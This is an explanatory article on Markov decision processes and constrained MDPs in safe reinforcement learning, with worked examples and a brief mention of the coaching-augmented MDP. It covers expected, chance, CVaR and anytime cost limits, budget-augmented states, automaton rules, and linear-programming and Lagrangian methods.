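# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning, and the coaching-augmented MDP (CAMDP)

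## Markov decision processes and the standard reinforcement learning problem

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step an agent observes its state and picks an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The model dates from the late 1940s and the 1950s, when researchers applied it to problems such as managing stock over time. It is now the usual formal setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by acting and observing the resulting rewards.

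The constrained MDP (CMDP) adds one or more costs to this model, each with a limit that the agent must stay within. The coaching-augmented MDP (CAMDP), which Watkins, Darrell and colleagues introduced in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022), adds a source of advice that the agent may use in training but not afterwards. The C in CAMDP stands for coaching, and the model's definition contains no constraint.

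### The model and its terms

An MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, r, ρ, γ), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s,a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. The starting distribution ρ gives the probability of beginning in each state. The discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of each next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

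The textbook section *Decision Processes* has an example small enough to solve by hand. In it, Sam is either healthy or sick and decides each weekend whether to relax or party.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.7 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.1 |

Partying always gives a higher immediate reward, but it also makes illness more likely, and rewards are low on weekends when Sam is sick, whatever Sam does. The discount factor is 0.8.

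A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. It is stationary, meaning that these probabilities stay the same at every step. A policy that puts all the probability on one action per state is deterministic, and Sam has four such policies. An agent could also follow a rule that depends on the date or on everything that has happened so far, so any claim about the best policy has to cover those rules too.

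The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the second, and so on. One can read γ as the chance that the process survives another step. With γ = 0.8 the weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on add up to 5, so even an endless run of weekends has a finite return. Because luck makes the return vary from one run to the next, comparisons between policies use its expected value. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows π. Averaging it over the starting distribution gives one score for the whole policy, J(π).

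Values in different states depend on one another, and the Bellman equation states how:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward expected now plus the discounted average value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, and for a fixed policy these equations are linear, so ordinary algebra solves them. If the policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick, the sick state's equation is V(sick) = 0.8 × (0.5 V(healthy) + 0.5 V(sick)), so V(sick) is two thirds of V(healthy). Substituting that into the healthy state's equation gives V(healthy) = 10 + 0.72 V(healthy), so V(healthy) is 35.71 and V(sick) is 23.81. The other three policies can be evaluated the same way.

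| When healthy | When sick | Value from healthy | Value from sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Relax | 35.71 | 23.81 |
| Relax | Relax | 32.81 | 21.88 |
| Relax | Party | 31.88 | 16.25 |
| Party | Party | 31.54 | 16.15 |

### What the best policy looks like

In that table, the same policy is best for both a healthy start and a sick one. Every MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this result the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". He calls such a policy uniformly optimal, to distinguish it from one that is optimal only for a particular ρ and may act badly in states it never reaches.

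The proof rests on a second form of the Bellman equation, in which the agent takes the best action instead of following a fixed policy:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

Substituting any guess at the values into the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation gives a new guess for every state. Applied to two different guesses, each substitution multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, because future values enter only as an average multiplied by γ. Repeated substitution therefore converges to the same unique solution, V*, from any starting guess. A policy that picks a maximising action in each state earns exactly V*.

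No policy can achieve a higher expected return than V*. If an agent follows any rule, however elaborate, for one step and collects V* from then on, the Bellman optimality equation implies that its total is at most V*. Repeating the argument over many steps preserves this bound, while discounting makes the final V* term negligible. Randomising does not help either, because the value of a mixture of actions is a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest. The starting distribution ρ does not appear in the equation, so the same policy is optimal whatever ρ is.

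*Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) contains a computer-checked proof that an optimal policy exists. This result depends on the agent seeing the state. When the agent gets only partial or noisy observations, a single stationary policy that is best from every state may not exist (*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, 2015). The optimal policy is also not always unique, because two actions can tie, and then any mixture of them is optimal.

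The guess-and-improve procedure in the proof is also a practical algorithm called value iteration, which is a dynamic programming method. For Sam, starting from a guess of zero everywhere, the first round gives 10 for healthy and 2 for sick, with partying the better choice in both states. The second round gives 16.08 and 4.8. Relaxing is now better than partying in the sick state, 4.8 to 4.24, because the calculation extends far enough ahead to include the benefit of recovering. Each round multiplies the gap to the true values by at most 0.8, so fifty rounds bring it below 0.001.

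Value iteration takes far less computation than comparing every policy. A robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies, far too many to compare, whereas one round of value iteration takes on the order of 40,000 arithmetic operations. Policy iteration, another dynamic programming method, alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to better actions. Linear programming can also solve the same problem.

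However, Feinberg and Shwartz note in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* that classical dynamic programming requires a suitable single objective, and usually cannot be applied directly when the aim is to optimise one quantity under constraints on others.

### Learning without knowing the model

Value iteration requires the table of rewards and transition probabilities, which the agent does not have in reinforcement learning. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the problem as one in which an agent must learn behaviour "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". The goal is still a policy with the highest expected return, but the agent has to find it using the rewards and transitions it observes as it acts.

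Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, divide the methods into two camps. A model-based method estimates the transitions and rewards from experience and plans with the estimates. A model-free method skips that step and learns values or policies directly. The standard model-free example is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of how much return follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

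Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the value of what the agent has just experienced, calculated using its current estimates, and the value it had expected. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose Sam learns this way, starting with every estimate at zero and always choosing the action with the highest estimate. If Sam happens to party on the first healthy weekend and the first sick one, both choices give a positive reward, so their estimates rise above zero while the estimates for relaxing stay at zero. Sam then parties every weekend, which is the policy in the last row of the table above and the worst of the four from either state. More experience doesn't correct this, because Sam never tries relaxing.

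An agent therefore has to explore, trying actions that do not currently look best to find out whether they are. Each trial may reduce the reward it earns, so the agent must balance exploration against exploitation, the use of what it already knows. One family of methods assigns optimistic value estimates to actions the agent has seldom tried. If Sam began with every estimate at 50, more than any policy can earn in this example, the estimate for partying would soon fall and Sam would try relaxing. Researchers often use regret to measure how much reward an agent loses by learning as it goes instead of following an optimal policy from the start.

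Regret in a simulator harms no one, but exploring on a real road or in a hospital ward means taking actions whose consequences nobody has yet checked, and some of them may be much worse than a lost reward.

### Several tasks in one model

The MDP described so far has one reward function and so one task, but many applications need an agent that can handle a range of tasks. One of the environments that Watkins and colleagues used is a small grid world of rooms and objects. One task there is to open all the doors in the blue room, and another is to put a certain ball and a certain key in a green box. The rooms and the available moves follow the same rules in both tasks, but different outcomes earn reward.

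A multi-task MDP captures this with one further ingredient, a probability distribution p(τ) over tasks τ. The reward becomes r(s,a,τ), and the policy becomes π(a|s,τ), a rule that takes both the state and the task as inputs. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return averaged over tasks drawn from p(τ):

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, τ) ], with τ drawn from p(τ)

If the list of tasks is finite, this is an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair (s,τ), with τ fixed at the start of each episode. The theorem above then applies unchanged as long as γ stays below 1. Watkins and colleagues also allow γ = 1, which the theorem does not cover. The practical difficulty is that an agent may meet a task it has never trained on, and it then has to explore again unless something it learned earlier carries over.

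### What a single reward leaves out

Suppose Sam's doctor allows at most 1 weekend of sickness, counted with the same discount as before, so that all of Sam's weekends together count as 5. Starting healthy, Sam spends 1.43 of those 5 sick under the best policy, which is over the limit, and 0.31 by always relaxing.

Sam could try to build the limit into the reward by subtracting 3 for every sick weekend. At first this works, because always relaxing becomes the best policy, with a value of 31.88 against 31.43 for partying when healthy, and the limit holds. But suppose the parties improve, and the reward for a healthy weekend of partying rises from 10 to 12. With the same penalty, partying when healthy is better, at 38.57 against 31.88, and sick time returns to 1.43, above the doctor's limit of 1. A penalty above 9 would bring sick time down again, but Sam would have to recalculate it from the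 new rewards even though the limit hasn't changed. A reward function sets trade-offs between outcomes, whereas the limit must hold whatever the rewards are, so the CMDP keeps the limit separate.

Reward also gives no information about actions the agent has not taken. Sutton, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, describes reinforcement learning as trial and error "with only delayed evaluative feedback", meaning the agent acts first and gets a score later. Watkins and colleagues write that a scalar reward "cannot convey information about alternative actions", such as going right and up towards a blue key to reach a valuable position in their grid world.

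When Sam is sick, for example, partying gives a reward of 2 and relaxing gives 0, so a first attempt at relaxing looks like a mistake. Its benefit appears only over later, healthier weekends. A friend who says "stay in until you're better" can spare Sam most of that trial and error. A reward bonus for staying in would not help in the same way, because Sam would discover it only after staying in. The CAMDP has a separate channel for advice like the friend's.

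## How a constraint is written into a Markov decision process

A constrained MDP keeps every part of the ordinary model and adds a cost function g and a limit d. The cost g(s,a) is a second signal that arrives at each step alongside the reward. It could be the fuel a car burns on a stretch of road, or 1 for each weekend that Sam is sick. Adding up the costs over an episode, with the same discount as before, gives a total

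G = g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + …

and J_g(π) is the expected value of G when the agent follows π. The agent's problem is now to

maximise J(π) subject to J_g(π) ≤ d

A policy that satisfies the constraint is called feasible. A model can have several costs, such as fuel and noise, each with its own limit, and a feasible policy must then satisfy every limit.

The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), covers the control of systems that have to balance several aims, such as short delays and high throughput. Altman minimised one cost subject to limits on the others. Reinforcement learning papers usually maximise a reward instead, which changes only the sign of the objective.

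Two of Sam's four deterministic policies are feasible under the doctor's limit of 1 when Sam starts healthy: always relaxing, and relaxing when healthy but partying when sick. The second has a cost of 0.63 and earns less reward than the first.

Discounting costs gives later accidents less weight. With γ = 0.8, an accident at step 20 adds about 1% as much to G as the same accident at the start. Some formulations therefore discount reward but not cost, including the one in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, also describe a limit on the average cost per step.

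### A choice between two roads

Suppose a lorry driver chooses between two roads, and the episode ends on arrival. The fast road has reward 10. It runs through a village, where each lorry brings one complaint, so its cost is 1. The safe road has reward 4 and cost 0. The limit d is 0.25.

If the driver takes the fast road with probability p, the expected return is 10p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 6p, and the expected cost is p. The return rises with p, so the best policy sets p to the cost limit, 0.25, for an expected return of 5.5. Always taking the safe road is feasible but earns only 4, and always taking the fast road earns 10 but has a cost four times the limit. The best policy has to be random here, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

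### What an average limit lets through

Each trip in this example has a cost of either 0 or 1, so an average cost of 0.25 means that on average one trip in four has a cost of 1. That rate may be acceptable if the cost represents a complaint, but not if it represents an injury.

The cost of a single episode can differ from the average by much more. A policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes and nothing in the rest has an expected cost of 10. It satisfies an expected limit of 25, although one episode in a hundred costs 40 times that limit. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used the same expected limit of 25 in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards. To address this gap, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability of a bad episode instead of the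 average cost.

Training can produce policies like this. In *SAUTE RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum in a task they had designed to make performance and safety conflict. The pendulum moved without randomness. Two standard algorithms trained with a limit on expected cost met that limit on average, but their policies produced low costs from some starting positions and high costs from others.

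### Other ways to state the limit

A per-step limit applies to each action separately:

g(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ dₜ for every t

The limit dₜ may change over time, as a speed limit changes along a road. This form rules out any single high-cost action but allows a long run of moderate-cost ones. An agent that incurs a cost of 0.9 at each of 100 steps stays within a per-step limit of 1 but accumulates a total cost of 90. A weaker version, E[g(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ dₜ, limits only the average cost at each step across episodes.

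Liu and colleagues separate per-step limits by whether the agent can check them before it acts. Storage capacity is easy to check because a known formula gives the space an action will take. Network latency depends on a system too complicated for such a formula, so the agent has to learn how its actions affect latency.

Forbidden states suit a robot that must keep out of certain places, such as a ditch. If U is the set of those states, the cost is 1 in U and 0 everywhere else, and the constraint becomes

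E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ ∈ U) ] ≤ d

where 1(sₜ ∈ U) equals 1 when the state is in U and 0 when it is not. With d = 0, this rules out every policy that has any chance of entering U. If every available policy carries some such chance, for example because the ground is slippery, then no policy is feasible and the designer has to accept a d above zero.

A chance constraint limits how often the total cost may exceed d:

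P(G > d) ≤ δ

The number δ is the share of episodes in which the designer will accept a violation. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) treats this form alongside the expected limit. A version for forbidden states, the joint chance constraint, limits the probability of entering U at any point in the episode.

A chance constraint limits how often the cost of an episode exceeds d, regardless of the size of the excess. With d = 25 and δ = 0.01, the policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 1% of episodes satisfies the constraint, and it would still do so if that cost were a million. A policy that incurs a cost of 26 in 2% of episodes violates the constraint, although it exceeds the limit by only 1 and its average cost is 0.52.

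Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes size into account. The constraint is

CVaR_β(G) = minᵤ { u + E[(G − u)⁺] / (1 − β) } ≤ d

where (G − u)⁺ is the amount by which G exceeds u, or zero if it does not. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) explains it as the expected cost in the worst (1 − β) fraction of episodes. With β = 0.95, that is the worst 5%. For the policy that costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes, the worst 5% consists of that 1% and another 4% that cost nothing, so the average is 200 and the policy fails a limit of 25. For the policy that costs 26 in 2% of episodes the figure is 10.4, which passes. The chance constraint and the CVaR constraint therefore give opposite verdicts on both policies.

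Some authors use the name CVaR for a different formula. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) uses it for a limit on E[(G − d)⁺], the excess over d averaged over all episodes. This average is 9.75 for the first policy, so a limit set under one definition of CVaR cannot be reused unchanged under the other.

The strictest forms hold with probability one, which mathematicians call "almost surely". McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints that must also hold at every moment:

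P( g₀ + g₁ + … + gₖ ≤ d for every k ) = 1

If costs are never negative, the running total cannot fall, so a limit on the final total already covers every earlier moment. A separate limit at each moment matters when an agent can recover some of its budget. McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car whose cost is the fuel it burns, with refuelling as a negative cost. If a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a pump and would add 30 litres there, its final total is 30 litres. That is within the 50-litre budget, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the pump.

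Each form gives a different answer to the lorry driver, even with the same limit of 0.25.

| Constraint | Formula | Best share of trips on the fast road | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | E[G] ≤ 0.25 | 25% | 5.5 |
| Chance of exceeding the limit, at most 5% | P(G > 0.25) ≤ 0.05 | 5% | 4.3 |
| Average over the worst 10% of trips | CVaR₀.₉(G) ≤ 0.25 | 2.5% | 4.15 |
| Never over the limit | P(G ≤ 0.25) = 1 | 0% | 4 |

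Lowering an expected limit cannot reliably replace the anytime constraint in the last row. McMahan and Zhu prove that if the expected budget is made small enough that the trained policy never breaks the anytime constraint, the policy's return can be arbitrarily lower than that of the best policy that respects the constraint. They also prove that a slight change in the budget can make the best achievable return under an anytime constraint jump. With a budget of 1, the driver can always take the fast road, for a return of 10. With a budget of 0.99, the driver can never take it and the return drops to 4, whereas under an expected limit of 0.99 the return would be 9.94.

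### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An agent under an almost-sure limit needs to keep track of the cost it has already incurred. Suppose the driver makes two trips, the fast road brings a complaint on a random half of days, and the total number of complaints must never exceed 1. Without keeping count, the driver can take the fast road on only one trip, because two could bring two complaints, so the best return is 14 without discounting. A driver who counts complaints can take the fast road first and take it again if nobody complained, which returns 10 on the first trip and an average of 7 on the second, or 17 in all. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps.

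The state of an ordinary MDP contains no record of spending. Sootla and colleagues add one in a method called Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented". They assume that costs are never negative. The agent starts with a budget z₀ = d, and after each step the budget becomes

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − g(sₜ,aₜ)) / γ

The subtraction removes the cost the agent has just incurred. Dividing by γ then raises the remaining budget, because later costs count for less and the same budget covers more of them. With d = 1 and γ = 0.8, a first cost of 0.2 leaves 0.8, which becomes 1 after the division. The agent can then incur a cost of 1 at the next step, because it will count as 0.8 in the discounted total. If costs are not discounted, the agent only subtracts.

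The new state is the pair (s,z). It still has the Markov property, since the next budget depends only on the current state, budget and action. The reward also changes:

- while z ≥ 0, the agent receives the original reward;
- once z < 0, it receives a large penalty −n at every step.

Sootla and colleagues write this as a cost to minimise, with n as the cost of being over budget. The result is an ordinary unconstrained MDP, so the Bellman optimality equation applies and the agent can use a policy π(a|s,z) that becomes more careful as z falls. If n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected cost would stay within the budget with probability one. A computer needs a finite n, so the solution is approximate.

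Only the environment changes, so programmers can apply the method to almost any learning algorithm by wrapping the simulator in a layer of code. Sootla and colleagues tested it on a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30. They trained each algorithm from five random starting points and ran 100 test episodes after each training run. Agents using their method never exceeded the budget, while agents trained to stay within the limit on average exceeded it in some episodes. This is good evidence that the method makes violations rare, although 500 episodes without a violation are still consistent with a true rate of about 0.6%. In the more complicated Safety Gym tasks, agents using the method exceeded the budget in a few episodes.

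Other tests examined the two parts of the method separately. On the double pendulum, agents with the penalty but without z in the state left much of their budget unused and performed much worse at the task. Without the penalty, agents behaved much like those trained with no constraint. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably because such large values disrupted training.

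Putting the budget in the state also lets one policy work with several budgets. Agents trained with a budget of 60 did about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets, although some episodes went over budget. Agents trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 stayed within budget more reliably. The method does not prevent violations during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by going over budget.

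An agent that knows each action's possible costs in advance can avoid the penalty. McMahan and Zhu add the accumulated cost to the state and remove every action that could exceed the budget. This can leave the agent with no permitted action later, unless a zero-cost action is always available. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) assumes that the agent can always do nothing at zero cost, so removing over-budget actions is enough to keep within a resource budget. This method would not prevent a collision or dangerously low blood sugar, which depend on what happens after the action.

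Researchers have also used the state to track costs under less strict limits. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions that Xu and Mannor tracked accumulated reward in 2011 to handle chance constraints. A limit on expected cost is harder to handle this way, because a policy can satisfy it even if a single episode goes over. Jiang and colleagues penalise only the episodes that go over, and prove that a large enough penalty always produces a policy that satisfies the expected limit. The policy may be more cautious than necessary, and as the penalty goes to infinity, the constraint becomes one that no episode may break.

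### Rules about history

Some rules concern the order of events and have no natural running total. Quint and colleagues give the example of dithering, in which an agent moves left, right, left, right, or the reverse. The last move is harmless on its own, and the agent's position does not show which three moves came before it.

They track such rules with a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. Each step of the MDP goes through the same procedure:

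1. A translation function turns what has just happened into a symbol, such as "left" or "right".
2. The automaton reads the symbol and moves to its next state.
3. A cost function assigns a cost to that state, usually zero unless the agent has broken the rule.
4. The agent receives the automaton's state together with the ordinary state of the environment.

For dithering, the automaton needs one state for "left", another for "left, right" and a third for "left, right, left". If the agent moves right from the third state, the automaton enters a violation state and the agent incurs a cost. The pattern that starts with "right" has its own states. Because the agent's state includes the automaton's state, the agent can learn that moving right is usually fine, but not after "left, right, left".

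These costs then go into an ordinary CMDP with a limit on expected violations. If the limit is zero, Quint and colleagues block violations directly. The program checks where the agent's chosen action would take the automaton, and if the action would cause a violation, it tries the agent's next choice. Looking one step ahead is enough to prevent dithering because another move is always available. A robot sliding towards a wall might have to brake several steps earlier, and predicting that requires a model of how the robot moves.

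In the Safety Gym experiments, the automaton recorded the distance to the nearest hazard in ten levels. Adding the automaton's state, with the learning algorithm unchanged, reduced violations in 9 of 12 combinations of robot and task and increased return in 7. When a simple robot had to push a box, violations fell from 50% to 4% of the level for an agent trained with no constraint, but return also fell, from 69% to 55%. The expected limit was 25 with and without the automaton's state, so adding it changed how the agent learned without changing the constraint.

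### Which forms convert into others

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven forms of constraint and asked when one can replace another. One form converts into a second if every constraint in the first form has a counterpart in the second with the same feasible policies. A conservative approximation is a weaker relation, in which every policy that satisfies the replacement also satisfies the original, but the replacement may exclude some good policies that the original allows.

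| Original constraint | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to forbidden states | Expected total cost | Converts, with a cost of 1 for each visit |
| Expected total cost | Expected cost at each step | Converts, with the expected remaining budget as the limit |
| Chance of ever entering a forbidden state | Expected number of visits, without discounting | Conservative approximation |
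| Total cost, with probability one | Cost at each step, with probability one | Converts, with the remaining budget as the limit |
| Fixed limit at each step, with probability one | Changing limit at each step, with probability one | Converts, by keeping the limit constant |

The conversions from a constraint on total cost to constraints on individual steps use the same remaining budget as Sauté RL. If costs are never negative, the total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the budget left at that point. This equivalence fails when costs can be negative, as with refuelling, because an agent could overspend at one step and bring the total back within d later.

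The converted limits also depend on the policy, so a designer cannot fix them in advance. Suppose the lorry driver makes two trips, with a limit of 0.25 on the expected total cost and no discount. The limit for the second trip is 0.25 minus the expected cost of the first. If the designer instead fixed the limit at 0.125 for each trip, the driver could no longer use the whole 0.25 on one trip, and would lose reward if the fast road were more valuable on one of the days. Wachi and colleagues consider per-step limits easier to work with, both in theory and in practice, but the conversion does not by itself provide an algorithm.

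A chance constraint can be replaced with a limit on expected visits, because the probability of at least one visit never exceeds the expected number of visits. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of entering a forbidden area can therefore limit expected visits to 0.01. This guarantee fails if visits are discounted, because late visits would hardly count. The limit can also be much too strict. If a robot that enters the area always spends five steps there, and each step counts as a visit, it can enter in only 0.2% of episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a suitable limit on an expected value can guarantee a probabilistic constraint without being equivalent to it.

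The expected-cost and probability-one forms are equivalent when the budget is zero, though none of these theorems connects them. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one, so a limit of zero on expected visits to a ditch forbids any visit. When the budget is positive, the forms differ, and Wachi and colleagues note that the probability-one forms usually give more safety and less reward. Their theorems do not cover CVaR or automaton rules.

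## What a constraint changes about the best policy

In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. With a limit on expected cost, the best policy can be random, as the lorry driver's was. It can also depend on how likely each starting state is, as Sam's best policy under the doctor's limit depends on how likely Sam is to start out sick. Both effects are easier to see if we restate the problem as choosing how to divide time between states and actions.

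### The linear program

The occupancy measure x(s,a) of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s:

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. All of Sam's weekends together count as 5, so a share of 0.2 corresponds to one weekend. Expected return and expected cost are now weighted sums:

J(π) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) / (1 − γ)

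J_g(π) = Σ x(s,a) g(s,a) / (1 − γ)

Both are linear in x. Neither is linear in the action probabilities π(a|s), because those multiply together over several steps.

Some sets of shares are impossible. Sam can't be healthy all the time, for example, because even relaxing sometimes leads to illness. Time spent in a state has to come either from starting there or from arriving there, which gives one flow equation for each state s:

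Σₐ x(s,a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′,a′). Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations. Conversely, any non-negative x that satisfies them belongs to a policy, which takes each action in proportion to its share of the time in that state:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′)

This also explains why, under a limit on expected cost, an agent gains nothing from remembering the past. A policy that uses the whole history still has an occupancy measure, and the formula above turns that measure into a stationary policy with the same expected return and cost. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) proves this for finitely many states and actions and a single discount factor shared by the reward and the costs.

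The CMDP is now a linear program that maximises J over x ≥ 0, subject to the flow equations and J_g ≤ d. Standard software can solve it efficiently if the transition probabilities are known.

For Sam, the best policy relaxes on every sick weekend, which leaves only the probability q of partying on a healthy one. The doctor's limit of 1 allows a sick share of 0.2. If Sam starts healthy, the flow equation for the sick state is

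0.2 = 0.8 × [0.8 × (0.05 + 0.25q) + 0.2 × 0.5]

and its solution is q = 0.55. The expected return is 34.6, against 32.81 for always relaxing and 35.71 for the best policy with no limit.

### Why the best policy randomises and depends on the start

The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and a linear program always has a solution at a corner. Without the cost limit, each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners along its edges, each corresponding to a mix of two deterministic policies. Sam's new corner mixes the policy of always relaxing with the policy of partying only when healthy.

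The number of non-zero shares at a corner is at most the number of flow equations plus the number of cost limits. Each state that Sam visits needs at least one non-zero share, so with a single limit, at most one is left over. In general, Altman showed that a CMDP with n limits has an optimal stationary policy that randomises in at most n states.

Sam could also randomise only once, by choosing between the two deterministic policies at the start and keeping to the choice. A 62% chance of choosing the policy of partying when healthy gives the same expected return and cost as before. But once Sam has chosen, the expected number of sick weekends is either 1.43 or 0.31, so the limit of 1 holds only on average over the random choice.

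The starting distribution ρ appears in the flow equations, so the best policy depends on it. If Sam has a 20% chance of starting sick, q falls from 0.55 to 0.3. If the chance is above 44%, no policy is feasible, because a sick start leads to an average of 1.88 sick weekends even if Sam always relaxes. Szepesvári gives a smaller example with two states and a real choice in only one of them. The best probability of staying in that state depends on the chance of starting there, so no stationary policy is best for every starting distribution.

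### When re-planning contradicts the plan

Suppose the lorry driver faces the choice of roads on only half the days and spends the others at the depot, with no reward and no cost. The limit is still an average of 0.25 complaints a day. In the morning, before knowing which kind of day it is, the driver plans to take the fast road with probability p if the choice arises. The expected cost is 0.5p, so the best plan sets p to 0.5, for an expected return of 3.5.

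The driver then reaches the fork and solves the problem again with the same limit. The depot is no longer possible, so the expected cost is p and the best p is 0.25. A driver who re-plans this way every time averages 0.125 complaints a day, half the limit, and earns only 2.75.

Both calculations are correct, but they apply the limit to different averages. Days at the depot lower the morning plan's average, so the plan can allow more complaints on other days. To be consistent with that plan, the driver at the fork would have to use a limit of 0.5.

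The policy with q = 0.55 averages 1 sick weekend if Sam starts healthy, but 2.33 if Sam starts sick. If Sam falls ill and applies the doctor's limit again from that weekend, no policy satisfies it.

In an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state does not depend on how the agent got there or on what might have happened instead, so an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv showed in 1996 that this property, Bellman's principle of optimality, can fail under constraints. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, give the example of vehicles searching a disaster area, where safety rules limit the probability that a vehicle is in certain regions at any time. These limits link the decisions in different states, so backward induction, which starts at the last step and solves each state separately, may produce a policy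 that violates them.

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, makes planning one step at a time possible again by adding a budget b to the state. Along with each action, the agent chooses a budget b(s′) for every possible next state, subject to

g(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s′) ≤ b

The driver starts the day with a budget of 0.25 and assigns 0.5 to the fork and 0 to the depot, which averages 0.25. Unlike the remaining budget in Sauté RL, this budget can rise without a refund of cost, because it is a share of an average over all possible outcomes.

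### The Lagrangian and its dual

The linear program needs a known model and a manageable number of states. A more widely used approach attaches a price λ ≥ 0 to each unit of cost above the limit. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ (J_g(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so maximising L over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λg. The highest value that any policy reaches is the dual function:

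D(λ) = max over π of L(π,λ)

D(λ) is never below the best feasible return. A feasible policy has J_g(π) − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its return. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best feasible return, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

In the original one-trip example, the Lagrangian is 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.25). It is linear in p, so its maximum is at p = 1 or p = 0, and

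D(λ) = max(10 − λ, 4) + 0.25λ

| λ | Best road at this price | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 10 |
| 3 | Fast | 7.75 |
| 6 | Either | 5.5 |
| 9 | Safe | 6.25 |

The minimum, reached at λ = 6, is 5.5, which equals the return of the best feasible policy, so the difference between them, called the duality gap, is zero. If the driver had to commit to one road, the best feasible return would be 4 and the lowest bound would still be 5.5, leaving a gap of 1.5.

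*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiplier as a price. This fits the driver example, where raising the limit by 0.1 raises the best return by 0.6, or 6 per unit. Sam's multiplier is 2.6 per sick weekend, just under the penalty of 3 that worked at first, and it rises to 9 once the parties improve.

The gap is zero in much more general problems. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove this for limits on expected discounted cost under two conditions:

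- the reward and every cost are bounded;
- some policy satisfies every limit with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.

The result holds even though the states and actions may be continuous. It is not obvious, because J is not concave in the policy, and non-concave optimisation problems often have a duality gap.

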